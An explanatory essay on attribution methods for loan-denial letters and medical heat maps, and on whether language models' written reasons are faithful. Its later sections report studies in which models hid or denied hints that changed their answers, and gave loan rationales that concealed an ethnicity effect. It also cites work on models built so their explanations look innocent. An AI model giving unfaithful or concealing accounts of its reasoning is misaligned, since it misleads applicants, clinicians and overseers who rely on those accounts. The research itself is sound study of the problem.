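Lenders don't have to tell applicants the direction of an effect, but many try to, and it's easy to get wrong. FinRegLab notes that models often assign the lowest risk to people who use a moderate share of their credit. "Credit usage too high" would then be false for someone who lost points for hardly using credit. To catch such errors, lenders plot the model's output against each input. They may then write separate reasons for "too few credit lines" and "too many", or constrain the model so that increasing an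 input can only move risk in one direction. According to *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, the online lender Upstart sums SHAP values within predefined groups of similar inputs, ranks the groups by their adverse impact, and runs a separate analysis to establish the direction.

A detailed factor such as "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" makes an error easy to spot, especially for someone who has never had a mortgage. But FinRegLab warns that it might lead other readers to pay their mortgage first and neglect other debts that would hurt their score just as much.

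Rewording an explanation doesn't help if the model itself behaves strangely. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) reports that unconstrained neural networks and boosted trees gave consumers "nonsensical explanations" in every case, while versions with one-way constraints gave usable ones. The unconstrained models' explanations may well have been faithful. If a model lowers someone's risk because she missed another payment, a faithful explanation will sound like nonsense. The constraints improve the explanations by improving the model.

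### Readable models or explanations afterwards

Some researchers would go further and use only models that people can read. An additive model with few enough factors qualifies, because its designers can show the whole model on a page, with one curve for each factor. They can also add and plot a few interactions between pairs of factors. Another option is a short list of rules. In the example, a single rule fits all eight decisions: deny anyone who has high utilization and either a delinquency or a short history.

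Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in 2019. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook chapter, summarizes her argument that an explanation computed afterwards only approximates the model it explains, so it can be wrong even when the model is right. Rudin considers that unacceptable when the stakes are high. According to the chapter, people who build gradient-boosted models reply that greater accuracy reduces losses and that regulators accept explanations computed afterwards once a lender has validated them.

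Rudin's objection is strongest against a method some lenders tried early on, in which they fitted a simple regression to imitate their complex model and then explained the regression. FinRegLab advises against using this method for denial letters, because the regression can't accurately measure what matters in the complex model. Baseline Shapley runs the lender's actual model. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025) makes the same defense of the Shapley-based methods the company sells to lenders. Running the actual model answers the objection that the explanation relies on an approximation, but three Shapley values still can't hold all the information in eight outputs. That is why the same three values also fitted a lender that would have refused the man again.

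Zest AI also claims that readable models are less accurate and still hard to understand without a computer. The evidence on accuracy in lending is mixed, partly because researchers compare different things:

- *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) reports that gradient boosting drastically improved on the model a bank was using to score applicants for car loans.
- *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used SHAP to find the most useful inputs in data from the lender Lending Club, then built readable models from them. With only 10 inputs, 88.5% fewer than the complex model had, performance was comparable.
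- Nair and colleagues compared two neural networks on their simulated customers. The measure was the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. A network with one-way constraints scored 0.797 on new cases and an unconstrained one 0.787.

The car loan result shows that a complex model can beat one bank's existing model, but the bank might have done as well with a better readable one. The Lending Club comparison is more relevant, though it covers a single dataset and needed a complex model to choose the inputs. The constrained network's score suggests that sensible limits needn't reduce accuracy, although the network isn't readable in Rudin's sense. A lender therefore has good reason to build a readable model first and to demand evidence before replacing it with a complex one. None of the three comparisons used patient records, so they don't settle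 the question for diagnostic software.

Using a readable model doesn't remove every choice either. The man can see from the rule that lowering his utilization would be enough to avoid denial. But he has both a delinquency and a short history, and either one combined with his high utilization leads to denial, so someone still has to decide whether the letter lists one or both. An additive model also requires someone to choose the reference profile.

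### Heat maps on medical images

A chest X-ray has hundreds of thousands of pixels or more, and a single pixel means nothing to a clinician, so clinicians could not read an additive model with a curve for each pixel. Developers instead compute how much parts of the image contribute to the software's output and show the results as colors over the image.

One way is to cover a small patch with gray and run the model again. Suppose the software gives the man with a cough a 91% chance of pneumonia. Covering a patch over his lower right lung lowers the estimate to 40%, while covering a patch beside his heart lowers it only to 90%. The software colors the lung patch red and leaves the other one clear, then does the same for the rest of the image. This is the same calculation as switching the loan applicant's factors back one at a time, with a gray patch as the reference. Exact Shapley values would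 take too long to compute, because an image cut into 196 patches has 2¹⁹⁶ combinations of covered and uncovered patches.

Integrated Gradients, which FinRegLab says credit modelers tend to use for neural networks, avoids running every combination. For an X-ray, it starts from a reference image, often all black, and gradually changes it into the real one. At each stage it measures how strongly the model's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. A pixel's contribution is the average of these responses multiplied by the total change in its brightness. If the factors in the loan example could vary smoothly between the two files and interacted in the same way, this method would give the same 1.4, 0.6 and 0.7.

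The choice of reference matters as much for an X-ray as it does for a loan. If the reference is a black image, a pixel that is black in the X-ray contributes nothing because it matches the reference, even if the darkness of a healthy lung is important to the diagnosis. Using a blurred copy of the same X-ray as the reference would produce a different map.

A heat map also leaves out the last of the five steps. It marks a place in the image but doesn't describe what is there, so a clinician or a separate program has to examine the marked area and write a description, such as "shadow in the lower right lung".

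## Where key factors fail to show the real reasoning

A lender can compute every contribution correctly and still send a letter that misleads the applicant. The method sometimes divides influence among the factors in a way that leaves an important one off the list, and readers sometimes read too much into an accurate list. Someone who can run the model has ways to detect most of these failures, but an applicant or patient who sees only the list usually can't.

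### Factors that matter only in combination

In the earlier example from Shanklin and colleagues, high utilization and a short history together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. A delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, so a letter with two reasons lists only the delinquency and the inquiries. Suppose an applicant has all four problems, which puts her 9.5 above the reference profile, and the lender refuses anyone more than 6 above it.

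| Factor | Shapley value | Drop from correcting it alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High utilization | 2 | 4 | 5.5, approved |
| Short history | 2 | 4 | 5.5, approved |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 6.5, refused |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.0, refused |
| Total | 9.5 | 13.5 | |

If she corrected either of the listed factors, the lender would still refuse her, but correcting the utilization figure alone would get her the loan.

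The lender can notice this by comparing the two columns. The Shapley values add up to the gap of 9.5, while the single corrections add up to 13.5, because the joint effect of 4 counts in full for both factors. If either high utilization or a short history is enough to trigger the whole penalty, correcting only one of them removes none of it, and the single corrections add up to only 5.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 in both cases, so the same letter would go to an applicant who could fix the problem by paying down a card and to one who couldn't. The lender should compare the columns factor by factor, since joint effects in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals.

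Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the 4 avoids counting the same effect twice, which is a good argument for it. But they point out that this supports the Shapley ranking only if a principal reason means a factor with one of the largest shares of responsibility for the gap. Regulation B doesn't define it that way. It requires the actual principal reasons and leaves open how joint effects should affect their order. The notice is also supposed to help applicants find errors and improve their position, which favors listing whatever would make the most difference if corrected. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule to settle this.

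A lender could avoid the choice by treating the pair as one factor. "High card balances for someone with a short credit history" would contribute 4 and come first on the list. The applicant would also learn more from it than from either factor alone.

### Inputs that carry the same information

Joint effects come from the model's formula. Correlated inputs cause a different problem, because the model can get the same information from more than one place. Suppose a bank has two figures for each customer's card balances, one from its own files and one from a credit bureau, and the two always match. One model uses only the bank's figure. Another gives half the weight to each. Both models give every applicant the same score, but one applicant's contributions might look like this:

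| Model and method | Bank's balance figure | Bureau's balance figure | Delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the bank's figure, baseline Shapley | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Uses both figures, baseline Shapley | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Uses the bank's figure, SHAP averaged over similar people | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Card balances are the leading reason in the first row, and delinquency is the leading reason in the second. Adding the two balance figures together would fix that. The third row is worse, because the bureau's figure receives 0.6 even though the model never uses it. This version of SHAP averages over similar people, and anyone who shares her bureau figure also shares her bank figure, so knowing the bureau figure is as good as knowing the bank figure. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research showing that this version can give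 large contributions to irrelevant inputs. That makes it a poor choice for denial letters, because the comments to Regulation B allow only factors that the lender actually scored. A lender can check for the error by changing the suspect input and running the model again, since an input the model isn't using will never change the output.

Chance can also decide which of two correlated inputs a model uses. In gradient boosting, the first tree to use one of them captures most of the information they share, so later trees gain little from the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) estimates this imbalance for equally informative inputs. Under its assumptions, the input used first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is their correlation. That is about twice as much at a correlation of 0.7 and 3.6 times as much at 0.85.

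The first pick can depend on random numbers used in training, so a lender that retrains the model on the same data may see the order reverse. Caraker and colleagues give the example of income and the debt-to-income ratio, each of which might rank first in about half of 20 training runs. They also report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their work is a preprint by independent researchers. It concerns an input's average importance across a whole dataset, so the 68% doesn't measure how often one applicant's letter would change.

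Retraining a model on the same data can change whether it relies more on income or on the debt-to-income ratio. Which model the lender ends up with is then a matter of chance, but a denial letter can still describe that model accurately. If the model that refused an applicant relied on income, then income is the accurate reason, even if another training run would have produced a model that relied on the ratio. The instability shows that the data gave no reason to prefer one input to the other, so an applicant who reads "income" and concludes that her debts were fine would be wrong.

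To find unstable pairs, Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least five models and comparing the rankings. They also propose averaging the contributions over 25 or more models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves equally informative inputs tied. The average is useful for studying the data, but it belongs in a denial letter only if the lender also scores applicants with the average of those models. Otherwise, it doesn't describe the model that made the decision. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) claims to prove that contributions for single inputs can fail even in very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and it offers a positive result for contributions assigned to groups.

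Correlation also makes proxies hard to see. Suppose a model isn't given applicants' ethnicity but uses an applicant's district, the hour she applied and the type of phone she used. Each adds 0.2 to her log-odds of denial, and together they predict her ethnicity fairly well. Her denial letter lists missed payments at 0.9, card balances at 0.7 and time in job at 0.5. These figures are accurate, but the letter omits the three inputs that predict her ethnicity, even though their combined contribution of 0.6 is larger than that of time in job.

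One letter can't show this, because a reviewer would need to add up the contributions of such inputs for many applicants and compare the totals between ethnic groups. Checking the rank of a single suspicious input isn't enough, since it may rank low only because the model got the same information from other inputs. Caraker and colleagues argue that using SHAP rankings to audit for proxies is unreliable whenever inputs are correlated, because retraining the model could reverse the result.

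### When two methods give different answers

Explanation methods often disagree about the same decision, even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to the log-odds for every percentage point of card utilization and 0.5 for every late payment. The applicant has used 90% of his limit and paid late once, while the reference borrower has used 30% and never paid late.

A gradient method measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input, and it ranks late payments first, at 0.5 against 0.02 for utilization. Baseline Shapley measures how much of the gap between the two people each input accounts for, and it ranks utilization first, at 1.2 against 0.5 for late payments. The gradient ranking also depends on the units. If the lender recorded utilization as a fraction instead of a percentage, the gradient for utilization would be 2, and both methods would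 rank it first.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree and how people respond. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. One had seen bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

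The researchers then compared six methods on several kinds of model. Their data included 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 inputs each, and 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven inputs each, from COMPAS, a system that scores the risk of reoffending. For each pair of methods they measured, among other things, how many of the top inputs matched, whether those inputs had the same rank and direction, and how closely the full rankings agreed.

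The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of a case. Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input's value. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The late payment example would lead us to expect this, because the first pair measures sensitivity and the second comes closer to measuring contribution.

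Some of the conflicts were severe. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan applicants, perhaps because their data had 20 inputs, which can be ordered in more ways than the seven in COMPAS. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may go wrong in different ways.

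The researchers showed pairs of explanations to another 25 participants, about half of them from universities, to see how people choose between conflicting ones. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, 66.7% of the time it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input only 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. In another third, participants said one explanation fitted their intuition better, which means they chose the more plausible explanation without checking whether it was faithful.

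Krishna and colleagues report that in 86% of responses, participants either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve a disagreement between explanation methods. That figure seems to be based only on the 14 participants who had encountered the problem in their own work, so it would be about 12 people. The paper's comparison of the methods is much stronger evidence than its survey.

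*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes adjusting the model during training so that different explanation methods agree more about it. A lender would then have fewer disagreements to explain, but methods that agree can still misrepresent the model's reasoning. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad agree with each other, yet both would miss that utilization accounts for most of the applicant's gap in the example. A lender that finds a disagreement should first check whether the methods measure the same thing and use the same reference profile. If they do, at least one of them is probably inaccurate; otherwise, the lender has to decide what its letter should explain.

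### Explanations made to look innocent

A dishonest lender could deliberately cause any of the failures described so far, all of which honest lenders can also run into. Krishna and colleagues cite 2020 work by Slack and colleagues showing that LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular explanation methods, can be manipulated. (LIME explains a decision by fitting a simple model to the complex one's outputs for similar cases.) A model can discriminate by race while its explanations point to harmless factors. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) also cites later research in which developers could exploit the differences between methods to build models that always come with harmless-looking explanations.

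A lender may not need to tamper with anything to get an explanation that suits it. It chooses the method, the reference profile and the grouping of inputs, and if several combinations are defensible, it can pick the one with the least embarrassing result. An applicant who suspects this can't show that another choice was the correct one. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations computed after a decision fail to serve their purpose in many legal settings, where the company that writes the explanation and the person who receives it have opposing interests. Shanklin and colleagues cite this work for the point that ambiguity lets companies select explanations that are hard to contest.

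A false letter breaches Regulation B however the lender produced it, but someone has to detect that it is false. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that explanations are hard to audit after the fact. A reviewer is more likely to detect a false letter with access to the model and to many real decisions. If applicants who match on every listed factor often get different results, something outside the lists is deciding their cases. It may be a collection of small, legitimate factors, but if the results differ along racial lines, the reviewer has good reason to investigate.

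### A theorem about what attributions can't tell you

Some limits apply even to an honest lender with plenty of computing power. Suppose an applicant earns $40,000 and the reference borrower earns $60,000, but they are otherwise identical. Two models both put the applicant's log-odds of default 1.0 above the reference borrower's. In model A, risk falls steadily as income rises from $40,000 to $60,000. In model B, risk first rises, reaching 1.2 above the reference at $44,000, and then falls.

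Income contributes 1.0 in both models because it accounts for the whole gap between the two people. But an extra $2,000 a year would lower the applicant's log-odds by 0.1 in model A and raise them by 0.1 in model B. The contribution reflects only the models' results for the two people, so it doesn't tell the applicant whether a small raise would help or hurt her.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this in a 2024 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output for the comparison cases. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each input gets the contribution it would get on its own. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley have both properties.

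Imagine someone who sees only the contributions and has to decide whether the model behaves like A or like B near the applicant's income. Her specificity is her chance of answering correctly when the model behaves like A, taking the worst case over all such models. Her sensitivity is the same for models that behave like B. The theorem states that, for every possible way of reading the contributions:

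specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity and sensitivity therefore can't add up to more than 1. A person who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on each, which also adds up to 1. So no rule for reading the contributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same holds for deciding whether the model responds at all to a small change in an input.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and at least some of the comparison cases must lie outside the range in question. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave in any way of interest near the applicant and to follow a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption, but linear models don't, and their contributions do show the direction. A lender can also rule out model B by constraining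 the model so that more income never raises the risk, but then the lender knows the direction from the constraint and doesn't need the contributions.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case, because a worst case over all possible models may have little to do with the models that lenders actually train. For a formula drawn at random from a very simple family with one input, they showed that the sign of the contribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approvals. For 20 cases per network, they moved an input up or down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. In almost every test, SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the results about as well as random guessing. On tables of data, simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes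 did much better, though they also failed in many cases.

Despite the theorem, the gradient reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. For a larger change, such as $2,000 more income, a lender can run the model once more on the changed file to see whether it would help this applicant. General questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would show whether a model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels of an image, with no false alarms and more than a 90% chance of detecting a response. That estimate assumes a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

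The theorem shows that a denial letter is a bad source of advice, though the letter may still be accurate. In it, the lender claims that certain factors account for the gap between the applicant and someone it approves, and Shapley values are one way to measure that. But an applicant who reads "income" will naturally assume that earning a little more would help, and income's Shapley value doesn't guarantee that.

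Günther and colleagues ask how much an explanation reveals about the model as a whole. Many decision trees could have produced the applicant's score, and an explanation rules out some of them. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining trees are less complex as a group than the full set, judged by how well they could fit random noise. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. Counterfactual explanations are uninformative about smooth functions in general, but they become informative if there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

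Günther and colleagues conclude that these explanations give no tangible information about a complex model unless the developer adds something, and they find it hard to imagine that current methods would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. The first conclusion is too strong from the applicant's point of view. If a lender truthfully tells her that lowering her credit utilization to 30% would have got her approved, she knows something useful about the model, even if countless other models would have produced the same result. But she can't learn from the letter what would happen at 35% or 25%. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers confirm an explanation for a whole region around the case. A lender could do this by testing a range of values and telling the applicant, for example, that any utilization below 35% would have been enough.

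### Heat maps can be right for the wrong reason

For medical images, researchers can compare a heat map with the place where a radiologist sees disease. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta and colleagues tested seven heat-map methods this way, and all of them located disease significantly worse than radiologists did. The best method, Grad-CAM, fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complex shapes. The models and methods are several years old now, so the size of the gap may have changed.

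When a map misses the disease, the map may misrepresent the model, or the model may have relied on something else. If the pneumonia software responded to signs of a portable X-ray machine, an accurate map might highlight a label in the corner of the image. That map would do badly in a comparison with radiologists, so a low score for location doesn't show whether the map or the model is at fault.

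A map that marks the right place can also mislead. Suppose the software highlights the lower right lung of the man with a cough, where there is a shadow, and a drainage tube from earlier treatment crosses the same area. The software may have learned that patients with such tubes usually have lung disease, because doctors insert them after making a diagnosis. Covering the area with a gray patch hides both the shadow and the tube, so the estimate falls from 91% to 40% whichever one the software was using. The clinician sees red over the shadow and assumes the estimate was based on it. If the software relied on the tube instead, it might miss pneumonia in a patient who has no tube.

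To tell the two apart, a developer could edit out only the tube and run the software again. A large drop in the estimate would suggest that the tube mattered. The developer could also check how accurate the software is for patients who haven't been treated yet.

X-rays don't normally contain gray squares, so part of the drop might be caused by the patch itself and not by the loss of what was under it. Shanklin and colleagues note that removing parts of an input can create cases unlike the model's training data, which can distort tests of explanations. If different kinds of patches, such as gray, black and blurred, produce different maps, the clinician has little reason to trust the details of any one of them.

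Tests on ordinary images suggest that the fine detail in a heat map may also be unreliable. Krishna and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between LIME's and KernelSHAP's rankings of whole segments of photographs, but only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on individual pixels. The two comparisons used different methods, so the size of the regions may not be the only cause of the gap. Bilodeau and colleagues found that every method they tested was close to random guessing on single pixels in images of digits and clothing and in small photographs. Neither team used medical images, but a clinician would still be wise to use a heat map to locate a region and ignore its finer patterns.

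### When an attribution is enough

An attribution shows what an output depended on relative to a comparison. It doesn't show the steps inside the model or whether the dependence is medically or financially sound. Defenders of these methods can accept this and reply that many uses require no more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals for developers to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model.

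O'Shaughnessy makes a similar distinction in banking. He thinks unreliable explanations have limited value for proving that a model complies with rigid rules, but are much better suited to a bank's internal review of its models, because reviewers can combine several pieces of evidence that would be inconclusive on their own. Reviewers might look for inputs that act as proxies, for example, or for signs that a model isn't robust.

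The reply is most convincing when a factor appears on the list. If baseline Shapley gives an input a nonzero contribution, switching that input changed the model's output in at least one of the mixed files, so the model uses it. A developer who finds "portable X-ray machine" among the key factors has found a fault worth fixing, even if the list is incomplete. An applicant can also check whether the information in her file about a listed factor is correct.

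A factor's absence from the list proves much less than its presence. The reference profile may share the applicant's problem, or the method may have split the joint effect of several factors into shares too small to make the list. A lender therefore can't show that its model ignores race by pointing to a list that omits it, and a clinician can't use such a list to rule out that the software relied on a tube. An applicant also shouldn't use the list to decide what to change before applying again. The lender can test a change directly by running its model on the changed file.

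## When a language model states its own reasons

To use an attribution method, someone changes a model's inputs, runs it again and records the result. With a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, a bank can instead submit a loan application and ask for a decision with reasons, and the model will write both in fluent sentences. These reasons are a stated rationale. The model generates them in the same way as any other text, a word or word fragment at a time, each chosen to fit the text so far, and nobody measures how the inputs affected the decision.

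A model's rationale usually sounds plausible because the model has learned from many texts in which people give sensible reasons, but that does not show the rationale is faithful. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that fluency makes an ungrounded credit rationale dangerous, since readers may find it more persuasive than the correct one.

### Before or after the answer

A language model's stated reasons can influence its answer only if it writes them first. If it writes "Refuse" and then "because of missed payments", it has already refused by the time it gives the reason. Reasoning written before the answer, known as chain of thought, can influence the answer because the model continues from that text. It may not, though, and much of the research is about how often it does.

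Developers train reasoning models to write a long working text and then a separate answer, which may include its own short explanation. A letter to an applicant or a screen for a clinician would normally show only the answer.

### Planting a hint

The standard test plants a hint that shouldn't matter. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the steps:

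1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again, but first add a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Count how many of the rationales in those cases mention the professor.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using a set of reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. In some prompts, the positions of the sample answers followed a pattern, and in others a supposed expert suggested an answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these hints systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their written reasoning.

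Anthropic's 2025 study applied the test to two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Rationales that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long rationale is not a sign of honesty. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that explicitly denied seeing any hint even though their answers followed it.

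Young repeated the six-hint test on 12 downloadable reasoning models, using 498 exam questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model family and training method predicted them better than the number of parameters did. The higher rates don't prove that models have improved since 2025, because different ways of judging the same rationales gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

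A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compares the working text with the answer shown to the user. Among 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, the hint appeared only in the working text in 55.4%, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgment rate in the first paper, but in 92.5% of its cases in the companion paper, the hint appeared in the working text and not in the answer.

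Young detected mentions by searching for keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "expert", which can turn up by chance in a working text thousands of words long, so the true gap may be smaller. A lender that keeps only the answer is still probably discarding the more informative text.

Zaman and Srivastava object to the test because a rationale that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. No short text can record everything that happened in the model. They ran the test on three small models, and at least 80% of the rationales failed. They then replaced the failed reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had influenced them even though it never mentioned the hint.

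They also measured how likely each model was to mention the hint at least once in 16 attempts. With the professor hint, one model had close to a 90% chance, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra attempts hardly raised that chance.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a rationale that omits a hint can still be useful. But a refused loan applicant gets only one letter, and US law doesn't let the lender leave out a principal reason. A letter that omits the deciding factor is inadequate for the applicant, whether researchers call it unfaithful or incomplete.

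### A janitor, a motorcycle and two decisions

Real loan applications contain many details that shouldn't affect the decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models from 2025 on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. One described a 55-year-old janitor in Ohio with an income of $156,564 and a credit score of 567, who wanted $115,486 for a motorcycle. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of this application that differed only in whether they described him as Caucasian or African American.

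The model rejected the Caucasian applicant, describing the income as exceptionally high for a janitor and raising the possibility of fraud. It approved the African American applicant and described the same income as strong. Ethnicity appeared in neither rationale. The figures in both matched the file, and a careful underwriter might well share the suspicion about the income, so someone who read only the rejection would have no reason to doubt it.

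One pair proves little, because a language model can answer the same question differently when asked twice, so the researchers compared 1,490 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 approved the minority version 6 percentage points more often, or about 89 more approvals. Using only the pairs with opposite decisions, the researchers tested whether the changes went one way more often than chance would explain. In those pairs, the model cited ethnicity as a reason in only 1.7% of its responses.

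The researchers didn't choose the details to test by hand. Another language model read 30 of the applications and suggested what might sway a biased human, then a language model wrote the paired versions. This turned up effects that an ordinary audit might not look for:

| Detail changed in the application | Effect on approval, in percentage points | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless English instead of frequent errors | 2.1 to 4.8 higher | Both Gemma 3 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
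| Formal instead of casual wording | 3.3 to 4.4 higher | Both Gemma 3 models |
| Female instead of male applicant | 1.5 to 2.8 higher | Five of the seven |

The first of these should worry a lender most, because errors in English can be a proxy for national origin. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" only to mean a systematic effect, and leave others to judge whether an effect is unfair. Every gender and ethnicity effect they found favored women or minority applicants, but they caution that other details in the applications may have influenced that direction.

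To check the method, the researchers gave one model secret instructions to favor or disfavor certain applicants. The method caught 34 of 40 such biases. But it can miss a bias when the model mentions a factor and dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan. The method would treat the background as openly stated even if it had affected the decision.

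*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used loan and bankruptcy data to compare models' explanations of whether each input raised or lowered their predictions with SHAP's estimates. The two agreed only a little over half the time on average, and prompts that asked for a rationale improved agreement moderately. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in SHAP, but with agreement this low, a lender can't rely on the models' explanations to tell applicants whether a factor helped or hurt them.

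### When the patient no longer has a fever

For diagnosis, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical facts in questions from four medical exam collections and checked whether the written reasoning changed to match. For example, they turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", swapped "mild" and "severe", or changed the patient's age or sex. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B's written reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness, and the model gave the same answer.

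The results for the 11 models whose reasoning they could read were:

| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 16.6% | 72.9% |

An unchanged answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and agreed that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. More strikingly, the reasoning mentioned the new fact in only about one case in ten. The reasoning might reflect a fact without repeating it word for word, so Xu and colleagues also had a language model judge it by its meaning. The share in the bottom right cell changed little, to 74.3%.

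A model may still have used the new fact without saying so, but two further tests make it less likely that the answers depended much on the written reasoning. The researchers cut, reordered or altered steps in the reasoning and let the models continue from the edited text. Across all 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. They also asked nine models to answer without reasoning first, and the median model did 0.4 percentage points better that way.

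Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, because decorative reasoning can still happen to describe the model's behavior correctly. But a clinician would be wrong to read it as an account of how the model reached the diagnosis. In 10 of 75 cases where an edit changed the answer, both clinicians judged the change harmful. In one of them, the model reclassified a patient with signs of sepsis as non-urgent after the patient's age or sex was changed.

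The 11 models were small by current standards, and exam questions are short enough that a model may be able to answer them without reasoning. Reasoning might matter more with a long patient record. The study has no reasoning text from the three commercial models it included, so it can't answer the question for them. A hospital can't answer it from success rates either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical decision support, argues that accuracy, consistency and consensus are all misleading signs that a rationale is faithful.

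### What written reasons are good for

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case for stated rationales. They reason that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do next. In their test, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

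gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 30%, because the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error. Across 18 models and seven datasets, which also covered diabetes and breast cancer, gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. A model's explanation therefore seems to contain some information about its own behavior that other models' explanations don't.

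This is consistent with the loan study, because a rationale can describe a model's main habits well enough to improve predictions and still omit a detail that shifts approvals by 6 percentage points. Even the best explanations left nearly two-thirds of the predictor's errors uncorrected. In the models for which Mayne and colleagues give figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong, and a clinician wouldn't know which explanations those were.

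Unlike a bare approval or refusal, written reasoning also contains factual claims that people can check. If a rationale cites two missed payments and the credit file shows none, the underwriter can spot the error without knowing anything about the model.

Some researchers also argue that models can't do sufficiently hard tasks without writing out the steps, so the text must show at least part of the real work. This argument is convincing when a model has to add up income from twelve bank statements, because an underwriter can check the sums. It is less convincing when a file has only a few figures, since that task is closer to the short exam questions that models answered just as well without reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues add that even necessary reasoning may not include everything the model used. A lender can at least test whether the reasoning is necessary by switching it off and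 comparing the decisions.

### Looking inside the model

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called internal representations, between reading a file and writing an answer. Researchers can examine these numbers instead of relying on what the model writes. In work that Young cites, Boppana and colleagues used probes, which estimate a model's answer from these numbers. They found that models often settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning that no longer affected it.

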